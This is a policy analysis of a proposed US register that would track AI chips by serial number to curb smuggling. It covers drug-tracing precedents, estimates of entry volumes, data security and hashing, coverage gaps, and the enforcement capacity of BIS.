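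It is too early to judge how well the full system traces drugs. The older paper version was easy to cheat. In January 2022 the drug maker Gilead said that distributors had sold pharmacies about 85,000 bottles labeled as its HIV medicines, with forged documents that made their history look legitimate. With electronic serial numbers, a buyer can ask the manufacturer whether a number is genuine, and if the same number appears in two places at once, at least one of the bottles is a copy.

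Drug wholesalers rarely scan every bottle in a sealed case. They scan the case and rely on the manufacturer's file for the serial numbers inside, so one wrongly packed case puts dozens of errors into the records. A register of AI chips that relied on rack numbers would have the same weakness, and one mistake about a 72-GPU rack could make the records wrong for all 72 GPUs.

Neither system keeps a central list, and chip tracing could work without one too. BIS could require every seller of controlled chips to answer a serial-number query within 24 hours, which would be cheap and would speed up cases like the Shanghai rack. But a trace starts only when somebody finds the item. A smuggled GPU in a locked hall in Shenzhen may never turn up, and a query system would give officials no reason to look for it. The strongest reason to go beyond tracing is that a register could flag a chip when its owner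 stopped confirming its location.

### How many entries a register would need

In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs and expected the total to reach 20 million by the end of 2026. He was counting two GPUs in each package, so the remaining 14 million are seven million chips as buyers count them, or about 5.6 million a year over the following five quarters. With the accelerators that Google, Amazon and AMD design, ten million chips a year worldwide is a reasonable round figure.

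Suppose each chip produces three entries: the sale to a server maker, the sale to a distributor or operator, and the arrival at a data center. The total number of entries then depends mainly on whether the register covers chips or whole machines, and on whether it covers the world or only data centers outside the United States. The table uses the earlier assumption of a million chips a year for data centers outside the United States.

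| What the register covers | Units a year | Entries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI chip worldwide | 10 million | 30 million |
| Servers and racks worldwide, if half the chips are in eight-GPU servers and half in NVL72 racks | About 694,000 | About 2.1 million |
| Every chip sent to data centers outside the United States | 1 million | 3 million |
| Eight-GPU servers sent to the same places | 125,000 | 375,000 |

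Repairs would add relatively few entries to the register. If 20 million chips are in use and operators replace 3.3% of them a year, the largest version would need about 1.3 million more entries a year, at two per replacement. Asking every holder to confirm its stock once a year would add 20 million, but each company could do so for all its chips by uploading one file.

These numbers are small for a computer. At 200 bytes an entry, even 30 million entries would need about six gigabytes, which fits on a phone. American drug distributors deliver around ten million medicines and other health products every day, so the largest chip register would handle about as many entries in a year as they deliver products in three days.

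Errors would be a bigger burden than storage. If 0.5% of entries were wrong, the worldwide chip register would produce 150,000 discrepancies a year. The version limited to exports would produce 15,000, which is still about eight times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025.

### Secrets, theft and hashed serial numbers

A complete register would show how much computing power each company has and how fast that is growing. Cloud companies would not want their competitors to see this, and Nvidia would not want AMD to see its customer list. US law already keeps most information from export license applications out of public view, and the same protection could cover register entries. Foreign companies may still not want to give this information to the US government. Their governments may want the information too. Malaysia, for example, has asked the US government who is importing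 chips into its territory. Giving each government access to the entries for its own country could be part of the agreement.

Theft of the data is a more serious worry. Chinese hackers read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, in 2023, so a database at the Commerce Department would be a plausible target. A thief would learn where the world's AI data centers are, and smugglers could use the genuine serial numbers to forge labels. A new database should at least use the newest encryption standards. McGuire notes that the day before the hearing, the National Security Agency urged organizations to upgrade their encryption.

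One common proposal is for the register to store hashed serial numbers. A hash function turns a number into a fixed-length code that is very hard to reverse, and the same number always produces the same code. If Gigabyte and a data center both submitted the hash of a rack's serial number, BIS could see that the hashes matched without learning the number.

Simple hashing would not hide chips' serial numbers, because they are too short. A 13-digit number has ten trillion possible values, and a single modern GPU can compute roughly ten billion hashes a second, so a thief could try every value in under 20 minutes. Mixing a secret key into each hash solves this as long as the key is stored apart from the register. But hashing does little to protect trade secrets, because anyone who stole the register could still count the entries beside each company's name.

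A register has a security advantage over location verification in that it changes nothing inside the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that adding location verification could make chips easier to attack.

### Small buyers, old chips and companies that won't report

It would be better for a shared register to exempt small owners from filing but make sellers report every sale. Exempting owners below a threshold is the usual way to spare small holders, such as a university lab with two servers. However, the CNAS smuggling estimate includes shell companies that buy modest quantities through resellers, and they would stay under any threshold high enough to exempt universities. If sellers reported every sale, BIS could still see that 40 new companies at one address had each bought two servers.

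Reporting by chip makers alone is the least burdensome option. Nvidia and a few others could start within months, but they often know only which server maker bought the chips. If the main server makers also reported, the register would cover most first buyers, and the number of reporting companies would stay in the dozens. McGuire points out that US rules do not bar sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, and that Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, was a main supplier to Megaspeed. The register should begin at the factory, because one that began at the border would miss those first sales.

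Chips already sold are harder to cover. A register that opened in 2027 would contain none of the chips that smugglers had already taken to China. Drug regulators could exempt old stock because medicines expire within a few years, but operators still run A100 chips from 2020. Makers could add their past sales to the register and ask each buyer what it still holds. McGuire wants investigators to do something similar now, working with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers. Many early buyers will have closed or lost track of their chips, but a list of buyers who did not answer would still be useful.

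The register would not cover chips designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies, so nobody could use it to measure China's total computing power, but that is not a reason to reject it. Brokers in Hong Kong or Shenzhen would not report either. Under a chain of custody, though, the records would end at the last company that did report, so officials would know where to start asking questions.

The register would also record only the names that companies give. McGuire, citing the New York Times, reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company. It had no customers and almost no money. A register entry for its first chips would have accurately listed a real buyer and address in Singapore, but BIS would still have needed to ask who was behind the company.

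BIS is too small to investigate 15,000 discrepancies a year, which is probably the strongest practical objection to a register. Software could return each one to the two companies involved for correction. If that settled 95%, officers would have 750 left, about two a day, and could start with those involving whole servers. The CAIS Action Fund similarly argues that location checks would let BIS concentrate its limited resources. Either approach works only if BIS acts on the cases that remain. The inspector general found that the bureau had lost track of some of its own checks, so it would need to fix its case system before adding a new source of alerts.

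BIS could start without waiting for Congress. The November rule already requires a license or a report for most new chips entering the five newly restricted countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. If BIS also required a file of serial numbers with each license or report, and asked the buyer to confirm it on delivery, it would have a small register for the region where most of the known diversion has occurred. Operators there want more chips, so they have a reason to comply, and within a year BIS would know how many discrepancies a register produces.
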